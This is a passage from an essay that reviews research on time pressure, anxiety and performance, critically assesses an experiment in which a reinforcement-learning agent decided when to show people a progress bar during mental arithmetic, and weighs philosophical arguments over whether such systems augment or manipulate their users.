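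It made sense for the students to hurry, because they did not know how hard the later problems would be and might need the time for them. Gonthier suggests telling people that the limit is enough for 95 per cent of test-takers to work at their own pace. That might reduce the harm, but the experiment did not test this.

Students with a time limit were also less accurate than students without one who spent just as long on a problem. Gonthier thinks they probably lowered their threshold, but that they also processed the problems differently, for instance by considering less information or guessing more. The change in processing is less certain, because a lower threshold alone could produce this pattern. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, quick and slow answers are equally likely to be right, and a lower threshold makes all of them less accurate. However, reasoning through a matrix takes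 many steps and may not fit such a simple model.

A limit can have this effect even when nobody enforces it. Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026), in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, asked 209 people online to solve 18 sudoku puzzles that each required a single digit. They invited some participants to complete the study within 20 minutes and others within 30, but did not enforce either limit. The 20-minute group took 51 seconds per puzzle and got 67.9 per cent right, while the 30-minute group took 63 seconds and got 73.8 per cent right.

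Of these experiments, this one most resembles a progress bar without a penalty. However, the researchers ran the two time frames one after the other, so they could not assign people to them at random. The groups were similar in age, gender and anxiety, which makes a real effect more likely, but the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant.

Studies of professional work suggest the same. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave 16 medical questions to 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, with some doctors and nurses. The participants answered first from their own knowledge, then again using a search engine for medical papers, with at most three, six or nine minutes to search for each answer. Afterwards they said whether they had had enough time.

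Searching raised participants' share of correct answers from 36 to 65 per cent when they felt they had more than enough time, but only from 31 to 41 per cent when they felt they had too little. They also replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often when they felt short of time. Their confidence was 46 per cent higher under low pressure than under high pressure, and their stress was 42 per cent lower.

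That difference can't all be attributed to the time limits. Van der Vegt and colleagues randomized the limits, but these figures compare questions by how rushed people said they felt. A difficult question can make someone feel rushed and also make them answer wrongly. Participants did slightly worse on the "high pressure" questions even before any time limit applied, which fits this explanation, although that difference was not statistically significant.

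Drawing attention to a time limit does not always do harm. In *Time on Their Side* (2025), 44 primary-school pupils took maths tests with and without a visual timer. They were less anxious beforehand when they had the timer, and their scores were about the same. Perhaps seeing how much time remained reassured them. In an experiment in the thesis *Do I have enough time?*, everyone had ten minutes for 30 word puzzles, but some were told this was enough time and others that it was too little. On average, this made no difference to their scores or to the time they spent on each puzzle.

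### Whether anxious or able people suffer more

Many studies have found that people with maths anxiety, which is tension or fear that interferes with doing maths, tend to perform worse at it. This doesn't mean that time pressure harms them more than other people, because they may lag behind just as much without a time limit.

Caviola and colleagues searched for research on this and narrowed 2,534 search results down to 19 articles on pressure and maths. Only three tested how anxiety and time pressure combine, and they disagree:

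- Plass and Hill tested 155 children aged about eight to ten. Under time pressure, the more anxious children did worse than the least anxious ones. Removing the pressure helped anxious boys a lot but did not help anxious girls.
- Tsui and Mazzocco tested 36 gifted children aged about eleven. Those with low maths anxiety did worse with a time limit, while those with high maths anxiety did equally well either way.
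- Kellogg and colleagues tested 30 undergraduates. The time limit hurt people with high and low maths anxiety alike.

The samples were small and the tests differed, so this is hard to interpret. Tsui and Mazzocco suggest that anxiety can sometimes help, and that it cancelled out the harm from the time limit in their anxious group. That is possible, but with 36 unusually able children the result could easily be due to chance.

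The newer evidence mostly suggests that anxiety makes little difference to the effect of time pressure. In the sudoku experiment, people with more maths anxiety solved fewer puzzles, but the shorter time frame did not hurt them detectably more than it hurt others. Sidi and colleagues therefore think time pressure affects people whatever their level of anxiety. Their sample was large enough to detect a big difference in how time pressure affects anxious and calm people, but it could have missed a modest one.

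Orbach, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Reading and math anxiety in children*, studied 311 German schoolchildren. If time pressure were especially bad for anxious children, anxiety should predict low scores more strongly on a timed test than on an untimed one. It didn't in maths, where the correlation between children's general maths anxiety and their scores was −0.23 with a time limit and −0.28 without one. In reading, anxiety predicted worse scores only on the timed test, where the correlation was −0.17, compared with −0.08 on the untimed test.

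Time pressure may explain the difference in reading, but the timed and untimed tests also differed in content. Orbach and colleagues also found that children felt more anxious before and after the timed tests than after the untimed ones. They attribute this to time pressure, but some of the difference may have been ordinary nerves about a test, followed by relief that it was over.

Ability does not clearly predict who is harmed either. Gonthier measured students' working memory and how much they enjoyed thinking hard, and neither made a detectable difference to how much accuracy they lost under a time limit. Gimmig and colleagues used a similar test but found that pressure from high stakes hurt only people with high working memory. The results may differ because high stakes create more worry than a time limit does, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

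Time limits changed the way able students worked. Without a limit, the students with the best scores spent much longer on the hardest problems. With a ten-minute limit, they lost most of this extra time, yet their accuracy fell by about as much as everyone else's. Gonthier suspects that the extra time brought diminishing returns. On a task where long thought helps more, losing that time might harm able people more.

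### Whether pressure ever helps one person and harms another

The example of the two people is realistic only if the same pressure on the same task makes some people perform better and others worse. The findings above do not yet show this. In most of the choking experiments, pressure harmed one group and left the other's performance about the same. Even if a time limit lowered an anxious person's score by three marks and a calm person's by one, it would still harm both.

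The most direct hint comes from a study by Mattarella-Micke, Beilock and colleagues. They measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in the saliva of 73 undergraduates before and after a stressful maths test, according to the University of Chicago's *A change in perspective could be all it takes to succeed*. Macmillan's textbook page *Performance Anxiety* reports that, among students with more working memory, higher cortisol went with better performance if they had little maths anxiety and worse performance if they had a lot.

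The relationship does reverse between people, and a calm person might plausibly experience stress as energy and an anxious one as a threat. But the study is weak support for the example. The researchers measured cortisol but did not manipulate it, so performance may have affected cortisol. The result also depends on splitting 73 people by both working memory and anxiety, which leaves few in each group. Everyone took a stressful test, so the study does not compare the same people with and without pressure.

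In Beilock and DeCaro's second experiment, people solved puzzles for which a simple method works better than an elaborate one. Under low pressure, people with less working memory did better because they were more likely to use the simple method. Under high pressure, people with more working memory switched to it too, and improved. Pressure can therefore harm people on one task and help similar people on another, for much the same reason. This is fairly good evidence that the task matters, but not that pressure has opposite effects on different people doing the same task.

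Testing people once with a time limit and once without would not be enough to show whom the limit helps, because luck affects both scores. Suppose that Gonthier's 20-minute limit lowered every student's expected score by exactly 1.25 correct answers, the average difference in the study. Given how reliable the test is, the gap between a student's two scores would still vary by about 2.5 answers (one standard deviation) through luck alone. Roughly a quarter of the students would then score higher with the limit, even though it had harmed all of them.

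In Gonthier's results, the spread of scores hardly changed with the time limit. The standard deviation was 3.4 answers without a limit, 3.7 with 20 minutes and 3.2 with 10. This counts a little against the idea that the limit helped some students a lot and harmed others a lot, since that might have spread the scores out. It doesn't rule the idea out, because a limit that helped weak students and harmed strong ones could leave the spread unchanged or even reduce it.

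So time pressure plausibly helps some people and harms others on the same task, but none of these experiments shows that it does. In a convincing test, researchers would give each person hundreds of short problems and show a progress bar on a random selection of them. They would measure speed and accuracy, use half of the problems to identify who seemed to benefit from the bar, and then check whether the same people benefited on the other half.

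## An experiment in which an AI decided when to show time pressure

Xu and Zhang's study comes fairly close to that test. Half of their participants saw the progress bar on a random selection of 100 sums. For the other half, the regulating agent decided when to show it. Xu and Zhang tested whether the agent could make people faster than random bars did, and it could, by about a fifth of a second per sum.

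In a typical problem, people judged whether 61 minus 26 was divisible by 4, with no penalty for taking longer than the five-second bar above it. Xu and Zhang used a bar instead of a clock so that people would feel time passing without attending to exactly how much had passed.

### Practising on a simulated person

Xu and Zhang trained the regulating agent on a simulated person because reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error. The agent needed about 50,000 sums before its behaviour settled, which at five seconds a sum would be almost 70 hours of mental arithmetic. With real people, they would have had to start again with new participants whenever they changed a setting. The agent also acts more or less at random early in training, which could have made the participants worse at the task.

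They built the simulation from about 25,000 answers that students had given in an earlier experiment, some with bars and some without. Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents*, describe that experiment and the simulation in more detail. (Their count there is 21,157 answers, and they kept the data of 36 students.) The simulation predicts each answer in three steps:

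1. A neural network that has learned to do the sums correctly works through the sum. Its internal activity serves as a description of the sum, which may reflect how hard it is.
2. Two statistical models use that description, and how far into the session the sum comes, to predict which answer a person would give without a bar and how long she would take.
3. Another network adjusts the predicted time for the effect of the bar.

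The last step borrows from the drift-diffusion model. Suppose the statistical models predict that she will answer "True" after four seconds, with a probability of 90 per cent. The simulated evidence starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 over four seconds. Five times a second, the network receives an image of the bar and slightly raises the evidence, slightly lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If the network mostly raises the evidence, it reaches 0.9 early and the simulated person answers sooner.

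In the standard model, random fluctuations produce mistakes. Xu and Zhang replaced them with a smooth curve because they think people doing sums usually grow steadily more confident. As a result, the bar can change how fast the simulated person answers but can't cause her to make mistakes, so an agent trained on her can't learn that pressure causes them.

The simulated person also has no anxiety and, going by the published description, no memory of earlier bars. The network's push depends on the sum and on how the bar looks at that moment, so on any given sum the tenth bar in a row would affect her just as the first did. This is odd, since Xu and Zhang think random bars work well because people get used to predictable ones. It is also unclear what the agent could have learned about timing. If showing a bar now doesn't change how she will react to the next one, the agent has little reason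 to hold any back, except perhaps that people speed up or slow down over a session anyway.

The simulation's predicted response times were wrong by 30 per cent on average. For a sum that took five seconds, that is an error of a second and a half, about five times the improvement the study later found. The simulation could still be useful, because errors in both directions tend to cancel over thousands of sums, and the agent mainly needs an accurate estimate of the bar's average effect. But the 30 per cent figure doesn't show whether the simulation provides one.

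### What earns the agent a reward

The regulating agent bases each choice on the person's average response time so far and her times on the last ten sums. After she answers, it receives this reward:

reward for one sum = R₀ − R

Here R is the time she took, and R₀ is a baseline time without pressure, which Xu and Zhang got from the earlier experiment. If the baseline is 5 seconds, an answer after 4.5 seconds earns 0.5 and an answer after 6 seconds earns −1.

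At the end of the session the agent receives one more reward:

final reward = (Δ − 0.1054) / 0.1054

Here Δ is the fraction by which her average time has fallen below the baseline, and 0.1054 is the target, a reduction of 10.54 per cent. The final reward is −1 if she is no faster, 0 if she meets the target, and positive if she beats it. A reduction of 5.3 per cent gives a reward of about −0.5.

The two rewards are really the same reward in different units. Over a session of N sums, the rewards for single sums add up to N × R₀ × Δ, so the agent's total is:

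total = N × R₀ × Δ + (Δ − 0.1054) / 0.1054

Everything in it is fixed except Δ. For 100 sums with a five-second baseline, meeting the target adds about 53 points through the first term and only 1 point through the second. Xu and Zhang included the final reward to make the agent aim for a large improvement over the whole session, but with these numbers it hardly matters. (The training sessions were longer than 100 sums, so it mattered even less there.)

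The agent's points depend on the user's speed and not on accuracy. With a five-second baseline, the agent gets 3 points for a wrong answer after two seconds and none for a right answer after five. It would get the most points from a user who clicked at random as soon as each sum appeared.

The reward doesn't count anxiety either, and showing a bar carries no penalty, so the agent gains from leaving the bar out only if the person answers faster without it. The agent may respond if anxiety slows her down, but if she is miserable and just as fast, its inputs and reward stay the same.

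Xu and Zhang relied on their instructions to ensure that people stayed accurate. That is defensible in an experiment that pays people to be accurate, but it would be much less defensible in a workplace where nobody had given that instruction.

### The trial

Xu and Zhang recruited 80 students, with an average age of 20, at a large American public university and randomly assigned half to agent-controlled bars and half to random bars. They lost one person's data to a technical problem, which left 79. After 20 practice sums, everyone did one session of 100 sums with bars and another of 100 without. Half of each group started with the bars, so that the effects of practice and tiredness would roughly cancel out. After each session, participants rated their attention and anxiety on a seven-point scale and rested for two minutes. The study took each participant 20 to 30 minutes.

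To set the pay, Xu and Zhang ranked participants by accuracy and used speed to break ties. The top three got $70 and anyone outside the top 30 got $20. Each wrong answer cost a dollar, but nobody's pay could fall below $10.

Under this scheme, someone outside the top 30 had nothing more to lose after ten mistakes. Ties were probably common among the most accurate people, which gave them a reason to hurry whether or not they saw a bar. So speed was partly the participants' own goal, though a secondary one.

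The main results compare each person's session with bars to her own session without them:

| | Agent-controlled bars | Random bars | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in response time | −0.297 s | −0.094 s | 0.014 |
| Spread between people (standard deviation) | 0.400 s | 0.320 s | |
| Average change in per cent | −5.3% | −1.1% | 0.025 |
| Spread between people (standard deviation) | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | |

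Over 100 sums, the agent's bars saved people about 30 seconds, and the random bars saved about 9. Going by these averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's advantage over random bars runs from about 0.04 to 0.37 seconds per sum. The advantage is probably real, but it might be tiny. The agent's improvement over no bars is more certain, because 5.3 per cent is almost five times its standard error. The 1.1 per cent improvement with random bars could easily be due to chance.

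Before the analysis, Xu and Zhang removed answers that took less than 0.8 seconds or more than 10, which they attributed to accidental key presses and absent-mindedness. Such exclusions are normal, but here they could affect the results. A person who panics at the bar might guess at once or freeze, and both responses would be removed. The exclusions could also hide a benefit, since a bar is partly meant to prevent absent-mindedness.

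### Whether people paid for the speed in mistakes or anxiety

Accuracy changed by about the same amount in the two groups (p = 0.925), as Xu and Zhang expected given their instructions. However, the test compared one kind of bar with another, so it would still have found no difference if both kinds had reduced people's correct answers by three in every 100. The earlier experiment did include people who never saw a bar, and Xu and Zhang detected no difference in accuracy between them and the people who did, but no group in that experiment had more than ten people.

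The study is also too small to rule out that people got faster by settling for less evidence before answering. Suppose they were right 95 per cent of the time, and the agent made them 4.2 per cent faster than random bars did purely by lowering their evidence threshold. In the drift-diffusion model, they would then get about 0.5 fewer sums right per 100. With about 40 people in each group and 100 sums in each session, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about two or more. The model fits mental arithmetic only loosely, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a speed-up this small needs only a small loss of accuracy.

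Attention didn't differ detectably between the groups either (p = 0.801). People tended to report less attention in whichever session came second, probably because they were getting tired.

The change in anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, either in points (p = 0.258) or in per cent (p = 0.132). These tests don't support Xu and Zhang's statement, based on how the scores were distributed, that anxiety was mostly lower with agent-controlled bars. For the percentage change, group and order interacted significantly (p = 0.016), meaning that the difference between the two kinds of bar depended on whether people did the session with bars first or second.

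The interaction is weak evidence. It appeared in the percentage change but not in the change in points (p = 0.157), and percentages suit a seven-point scale poorly, because going from 1 to 2 counts as a rise of 100 per cent and going from 6 to 7 as only 17 per cent. Xu and Zhang also ran 24 of these tests in total, so about one would come out significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. Still, the interaction is a reason not to conclude that the bars had no effect on anxiety. As with accuracy, the comparison between groups leaves open whether bars of either kind made people more anxious than no bars.

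### Half the target

The agent aimed for a reduction of 10.5 per cent, and Xu and Zhang report that it achieved this with the simulated person. With real people, the reduction was 5.3 per cent. The obvious explanation is that the simulation isn't realistic enough, and they acknowledge that moving from a simulation to the real world is rarely perfect. The target itself was also doubtful.

It came from the earlier experiment, in which Xu and Zhang had divided people into four groups. They split each session into five blocks and measured how much faster people were in the later blocks than in the first:

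| When the bar appeared | People | Average change in response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 10 | −1.2% |
| On every sum | 9 | −5.4% |
| On a random half of the sums | 7 | −10.5% |
| According to a hand-written rule | 10 | −3.4% |

The target is the figure for the best group, the random one, which had seven people. The best result among several small groups usually overstates true performance, because luck helped it come first. The only significant difference between any two groups was between random bars and no bars (p = 0.039).

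The two percentages also measure different things. The 10.5 per cent is how much people sped up during a session that had bars from the start, so it includes any benefit from practice. The 5.3 per cent compares a session with bars to a session without. Random bars achieved only 1.1 per cent on that second measure. We therefore learn little from the agent getting halfway to its target, and the comparison with random bars in the same trial is a better guide to how well it did.

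### How many people it failed to help

Some people may have got slower with the agent's bars, even though the average improvement was 5.3 per cent. If the changes followed a bell curve with this average and a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, about 22 per cent of people (roughly 9 out of 40) would have been no faster with the agent's bars than with none. The same calculation using the changes in seconds gives 23 per cent. For random bars, the estimates are 45 per cent from the percentage changes and 38 per cent from the changes in seconds.

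These are estimates, not counts. Xu and Zhang plot the change for every participant, but in the text they say only that the agent did not speed up a "few participants". Nine out of 40 is more than most people would call a few. The true number could well be lower, because a handful of people who improved a lot would widen the spread and make the bell curve a poor fit.

Some of the people who got slower with the bars probably did so by chance. If a person's times vary by about two seconds from one sum to the next, which seems plausible, the difference between two sessions of 100 sums will vary by about 0.28 seconds through chance alone. About 15 per cent of people would then look slower with the bars even if the bars had sped everyone up by exactly 0.297 seconds. By the same reasoning, some people who looked faster were not helped. Others may have got faster but done worse, like the worrier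 in the earlier example.

Researchers could learn more about individuals from the random group's data than the published analysis reports. Each person in that group did about 50 sums with the bar and about 50 without it, in a random order within one session. That is a small version of the test described above, and Xu and Zhang have released the data needed to run it. Fifty sums of each kind are probably too few to learn much about any one person, but they might be enough to show whether the bar affects people differently at all.

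### Whether adapting to the person made the difference

The random group saw the bar on about half the sums throughout. The agent showed it on more than half of the first 20 sums, then immediately showed it less often, and then gradually more often until the end. Response times fell steadily over the session in the agent's group, while in the random group they fell at first and then rose. Xu and Zhang think this reflects the agent's ability to adapt by withdrawing the bar when pressure slows people down and bringing it back when pressure does no harm.

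That may be right, but the same pattern could arise without adapting to the person. Perhaps it helps to have a lot of pressure at the start, then a break, then gradually more pressure, and a timetable could provide that sequence without any information about the person.

The standard way to separate these explanations is a yoked control. Researchers would pair each person in the agent's group with a second person, who would see the bar on the same sums regardless of her own performance. If she sped up just as much, the schedule of the bars would explain the improvement. Xu and Zhang's trial had no such group, so it shows that the agent's bars worked better than random bars, but not that they did so because the agent watched the person.

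They didn't compare the agent with a simple rule either. They left the hand-written rule out of the trial because random bars had done better in the earlier experiment, but the 3.4 and 10.5 per cent came from ten and seven people, and the difference was not significant. Their two papers also describe the rule in nearly opposite ways. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* says the rule removed the bar when performance dropped, while Xu and Zhang's paper on the simulation says it showed the bar when people had become slow and inaccurate. At least in the second description, the rule took account of recent accuracy, unlike the agent that replaced it.

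### What participants said

Xu and Zhang interviewed participants informally afterwards. Most said that the bar made them feel pressed for time and that they raced it even though they knew it meant nothing.

One person in the random group said the bar kept him from focusing on the sums. Another said the random bars were mostly a distraction because they came and went. A woman in the agent's group found the bar distracting and stressful at first, but got used to it after it had appeared a few more times. In the pilot study, the bar didn't bother one participant much while she was fresh, but it made her more anxious as she got tired.

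Xu and Zhang suggest that the agent cut back on pressure after the first 20 sums because it had learned from the simulation that pressure causes more anxiety later on. This is hard to believe, because the simulated person has no anxiety. The timing doesn't fit either, because the agent increased the pressure from the second block to the last, just when the pilot participant would have been getting tired. It also applied the most pressure at the start, when the woman in its group found the bar hardest to bear.

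The interviews are still a useful record of how the bar felt, but they can't show that the agent's bars were less stressful than random ones, because Xu and Zhang quote only a few people and do not count how many in each group felt anxious.

### What the trial left out

Participants in the trial couldn't choose when to see the bar. A third group with an on–off switch would have shown whether the agent chooses better than the person it regulates. People might fail to notice their attention drifting and so use the switch badly. But they have information that the agent doesn't have, such as whether they feel anxious or have just guessed.

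Everyone in the agent's group also had the same agent, trained on one simulated person meant to represent people in general. Xu and Zhang suggest adjusting the agent to each user, which might help the people it failed to speed up, though they haven't shown that it would.

The session with bars lasted only 100 sums, or perhaps ten minutes. This is too short to show whether the effect wears off, the stress builds up, or people become better at arithmetic once the bar is gone. Most participants were also about 20 years old and at the same university.

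Xu and Zhang measured anxiety with a single question on a seven-point scale. They mention the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, as a better measure, but worry that answering so many questions would itself stress people and affect the results. That's a real problem for a study of anxiety, though it seems solvable, for instance by giving the questionnaire only at the end of each session.

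Xu and Zhang propose an adaptive version of the Pomodoro timer, a popular tool that divides work into timed stretches. The timer would appear when a user is absent-minded and disappear when she is anxious. Their current agent could not do this because it has no measure of anxiety. They also suggest that the same agent might work on other tasks without retraining, since it needs only response times. But this means that it would push for speed in the same way on a task where speed is harmful.

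### Better simulated people

The simulated person has since become a project of its own. *CogReact* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) presents a version of the model tested on several mental tasks and under different environmental influences, so progress bars and sums are now just one case. According to their conference slides, Xu and Zhang ultimately want to build a "digital twin" of human cognition, on which designers could test an intervention before using it on anyone.

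The most relevant advance for the progress bar is that the model can represent particular people. According to the plain-language summary of *CogReact*, it captures differences between people's behavior as well as general trends. In the 2023 paper, Xu and Zhang had already trained separate models on individual students and tested whether a model could predict the response times of a student whose data was not used to train it. In most cases their model made smaller errors than a version without the drift-diffusion component, and it trained in about 4 minutes instead of 38.

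Fast training would make it practical to build a model of each user for an agent to practise on, but collecting the data would take longer. Each individual model relied on a student doing about 600 sums over two days, at roughly an hour a day, which is a lot to ask of someone before the system can start to help. *CogReact* also studies how to predict people, not how to regulate them, so it doesn't test whether an agent that practised on a model of one person would work better for that person than the general agent did.

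A personal model of this kind wouldn't fix the gap in the reward either. In the 2023 version, the bar still affects only how long the simulated person takes, and Xu and Zhang leave the relationship between speed and accuracy to future work. An agent could practise on a near-perfect model of how the bar changes a person's response times and still have no information about whether the bar makes that person careless or anxious.

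## The view that this is augmentation

The woman at the screen already wants to do her sums well, and the progress bar doesn't give her a new goal. If it makes her faster without making her less accurate, it helps her do what she already wanted to do. People who call this augmentation think little more needs explaining.

Xu and Zhang compare their system with coffee and energy drinks, which people drink to raise their arousal, and with the drugs some people take for the same reason. Too much of any of these can damage their health, so a bar on a screen looks like one of the milder options. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define cognitive enhancement as any extension of the mind's core capacities that comes from improving how a person processes information, inside or outside the head. This is broad enough to include the bar, the drinks and the drugs. Their main example is education,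 and they suspect that drugs and implants are controversial mostly because they are new.

Some devices would change more than a person's performance. In *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) imagine a woman called Alice whose brain implant detects signs of depression and, without her knowledge, stimulates her brain to lift her mood. Alice becomes happier, but she used to be a pessimist who found meaning in intellectual work, and her new cheerfulness feels alien to her. A defender of the progress bar can agree that something has gone wrong for Alice and still defend the bar, because it is in plain view and the woman at the screen presumably cares about the same things after the session as she did before.

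### The parity argument

The case for augmentation is easiest to assess as an argument in four steps:

1. She may put herself under time pressure to do better at a task she has chosen, and she may ask a coach to do it for her.
2. The program puts her under the same kind of pressure, for the same purpose and with much the same effect.
3. Whether an influence wrongs her depends on how it affects her, not on what delivers it.
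4. So if the coach does not wrong her, neither does the program.

Few people would reject step 1. Krueger, in *Music as Affective Scaffolding*, describes scrolling through a music player for a track to get him through a hard workout. Colombetti and Krueger, in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, add that people trust a song to make them feel a certain way, whereas they trust a map to be accurate. Someone could trust the progress bar the way they trust a song, even while knowing that the five seconds mean nothing.

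People also set themselves deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance*, studied students who could hand in all their papers at the end of the course or commit to earlier dates and lose marks if they missed them. Most committed to earlier dates. Self-set deadlines improved performance, but less than some deadlines imposed by others. This gives people a reason to let something else set their deadlines.

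Step 3 is more controversial. The philosopher Neil Levy defends a version of it, which he calls the parity principle. It holds that when someone intervenes in a mind, whether her own or another person's, only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means. His opponents, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, think direct interventions are worse because they bypass a person's psychological capacities and leave her with less control. Levy replies that indirect influences, which she does process psychologically, can damage her control just as much, and that for now they threaten people's autonomy far more often than direct ones.

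This does less to defend the progress bar than it might seem. The bar already influences her indirectly, since she has to see it and react to it, so nobody was objecting that it tampers with her brain. The principle can also count against a bar. If one affected someone as badly as a harmful drug, the fact that it was only a bar would not excuse it. Step 3 is plausible only if "how it affects her" includes how much control she has over what is happening, as well as how fast she answers.

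Bostrom and Roache make a comparison closer to the coach, citing Roache's earlier argument that there is no significant general difference between taking a "smart drug" for an exam and hiring a private tutor. But that argument was about whether the drugs are a form of cheating, so it doesn't show that a machine treats its user as well as a good tutor would.

### Tools as parts of a person's thinking

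A more ambitious defence is that, once she is used to the bar, it becomes part of how she thinks and so no longer acts on her from outside. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that tools can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. They argue that a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens on a screen.

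Someone doing sums at speed has to keep rough track of her time and urge herself on. The bar could do part of this for her. The program also responds to her times while she responds to the bar, which is the kind of two-way link Clark and Chalmers look for.

But they also require the link to be reliable. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he nearly always consults it, can do so easily and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some point, though they are less sure that this is necessary. These are tests for beliefs, so a progress bar need not pass them all. Still, the bar in Xu and Zhang's trial does badly on them, because the participants neither controlled it nor believed that five seconds mattered. A bar that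 someone had used for months and could call up at will would have a better claim to be part of her mind.

The moral conclusion is a separate matter, and philosophers disagree about it. Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, concludes that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. In his book *Neuroethics* he goes further and says that, other things being equal, altering the external props someone thinks with is ethically on a par with altering her brain. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, points out that this needs the extra premise that everything that contributes to a mind has equal moral value, which he doubts. Covering up the paper on which someone is doing sums does not seem as bad as using magnetic stimulation to disable the part of her brain she is calculating with. DeMarco and Ford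 (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, also reject Levy's strong claim.

Levy's weaker version does not depend on where the mind ends. It treats the two kinds of alteration alike only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. This is enough for the parity argument, so a defender of the bar can do without the extended mind, and may be better off without it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the bar is part of the user's mind, a company that changes the program without asking her might be doing something much more serious than updating an app.

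Heath and Anderson's *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2009) applies the idea to willpower, which suits the progress bar better. They argue that people often control themselves by arranging their lives so that they don't need much willpower. In a later note, *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (2013), Anderson treats the ability to carry out one's own chosen intentions as one dimension of autonomy, and says that outside supports can strengthen it. On this view, a bar that helps a woman do the sums she has decided to do might increase her autonomy. This is probably the best argument that the bar augments her, because it explains why help with concentration is valuable even when it teaches her nothing.

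### Why an adaptive program might treat her better than a clock

A clock on the wall puts pressure on everyone in the room, including the people it harms. Gonthier's students did worse with a 20-minute limit even though nearly all of them had enough time. A program could notice that someone does worse under pressure and remove the bar for them. Xu and Zhang call time pressure "a mixed blessing" and built their system to handle this problem. Bostrom and Roache argue more generally that the same enhancement won't suit everyone, because its benefit depends on a person's values and circumstances.

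This is a good argument for adapting to people. A teacher who covers the clock for a flustered pupil shows her more respect than one who says the rules are the same for everybody. But the teacher responds to the pupil's distress itself, while Xu and Zhang's agent can respond to distress only if it slows the person down.

Even a slowdown is hard to detect quickly. Suppose the bar makes someone 0.4 seconds slower per sum, and her times usually vary by about two seconds from one sum to the next. The average of her last ten sums will then vary by about 0.6 seconds by chance, which is more than the slowdown. She would have to do around 200 sums with the bar and 200 without it, over half an hour of arithmetic, before the slowdown was twice its standard error. A program could detect much sooner that someone had frozen completely, and it could learn about smaller effects over weeks of use. But in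 a ten-minute session it can't reliably identify the people whom the bar slightly harms.

Bostrom and Roache also conclude from the differences between people that individuals are in many cases best placed to decide for themselves whether and how to enhance their abilities. So the argument from adaptation supports an off switch at least as strongly as it supports a program that adapts to the user. The two can work together, with the program choosing the timing and the user deciding whether to use it at all.

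### A coach can answer questions and see distress

A coach can tell a runner why he wants another fast lap, and he can see when she is about to be sick. The regulating agent can't explain its choices or see when the person is struggling. A defender might reply that coffee and kitchen timers can't do these things either, and nobody thinks they wrong the people who use them.

That reply overlooks that she decides when to drink the coffee and can stop if her hands start shaking. A coach takes over some of these decisions, and people accept this partly because he can see how they are doing and has to answer for what he does. The agent makes decisions as a coach does, but it has almost no information about her distress.

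Lyreskog and colleagues name two things that AI adds to devices that connect to the brain, opacity and learning, and much of their discussion applies here. Opacity means that people can observe a system's inputs and outputs but can't tell exactly why it did what it did. Human beings are opaque too, and Lyreskog and colleagues cite evidence that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. So the coach's stated reason for the extra lap may not be the real one. But the runner can still argue with him, and he can change his mind when she says her knee hurts.

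The greater worry, raised by Lyreskog and colleagues, is that an AI involved in someone's thinking could learn which reasons she finds acceptable and give her those. Adding a chat window to the progress bar would therefore not be enough, because it might give her a soothing explanation that has nothing to do with why the bar appeared.

Simpler measures would meet most of the objection. The program could ask her now and then how she feels, and stop showing the bar if she says she is anxious. It could also count her mistakes. She wouldn't have to understand the program's reasons as long as she could overrule it. The objection is therefore strong against the system that Xu and Zhang tested but weak against automation in general.

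### A better score may not mean a better ability

Bostrom and Roache say that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improve performance on a laboratory test by 10 to 20 per cent at best, and that it is unclear how much of this gain carries over to real tasks. A drug might raise performance on one task while subtly lowering it on untested ones. The improvement in Xu and Zhang's study was only about 5 per cent, on a single kind of sum. Lyreskog and colleagues use a definition on which a change counts as human enhancement only if it tends to promote a person's well-being, which saving half a minute over 100 sums would rarely do.

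One reply is that help can be real without leaving a lasting ability. Heath and Anderson point out that most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads because they can't hold the intermediate results in memory. With pencil and paper they can do it, and people count that as a real improvement even though it disappears when the pencil is taken away.

This reply succeeds if she wants the sums done, but not if she is practising to get better at arithmetic. Heath and Anderson also describe older Chinese merchants who trained on an abacus and can often do long calculations without one, sometimes moving their fingers slightly as they picture the beads. Perhaps someone who practises with a progress bar could similarly learn to pace herself without it, but Xu and Zhang's trial was too short to show this. The tools also differ in that an abacus gives people a method for doing sums, while the bar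 only hurries them through whatever method they already have, and some people under pressure switch to a worse one.

A user could also come to depend on the bar. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe an architect who has worked with one design program for so long that without it she could lose abilities she thinks of as her own. Such dependence is not a decisive objection, since many people can't work without coffee, but it is a reason to find out how people manage without the bar after months of using it.

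### Agreeing to a task is not agreeing to every kind of pressure

A marathon runner wants to run fast, but she hasn't agreed to let her coach set a dog on her. Similarly, a woman who has chosen to do sums and wants to do them quickly may not accept everything that would speed her up.

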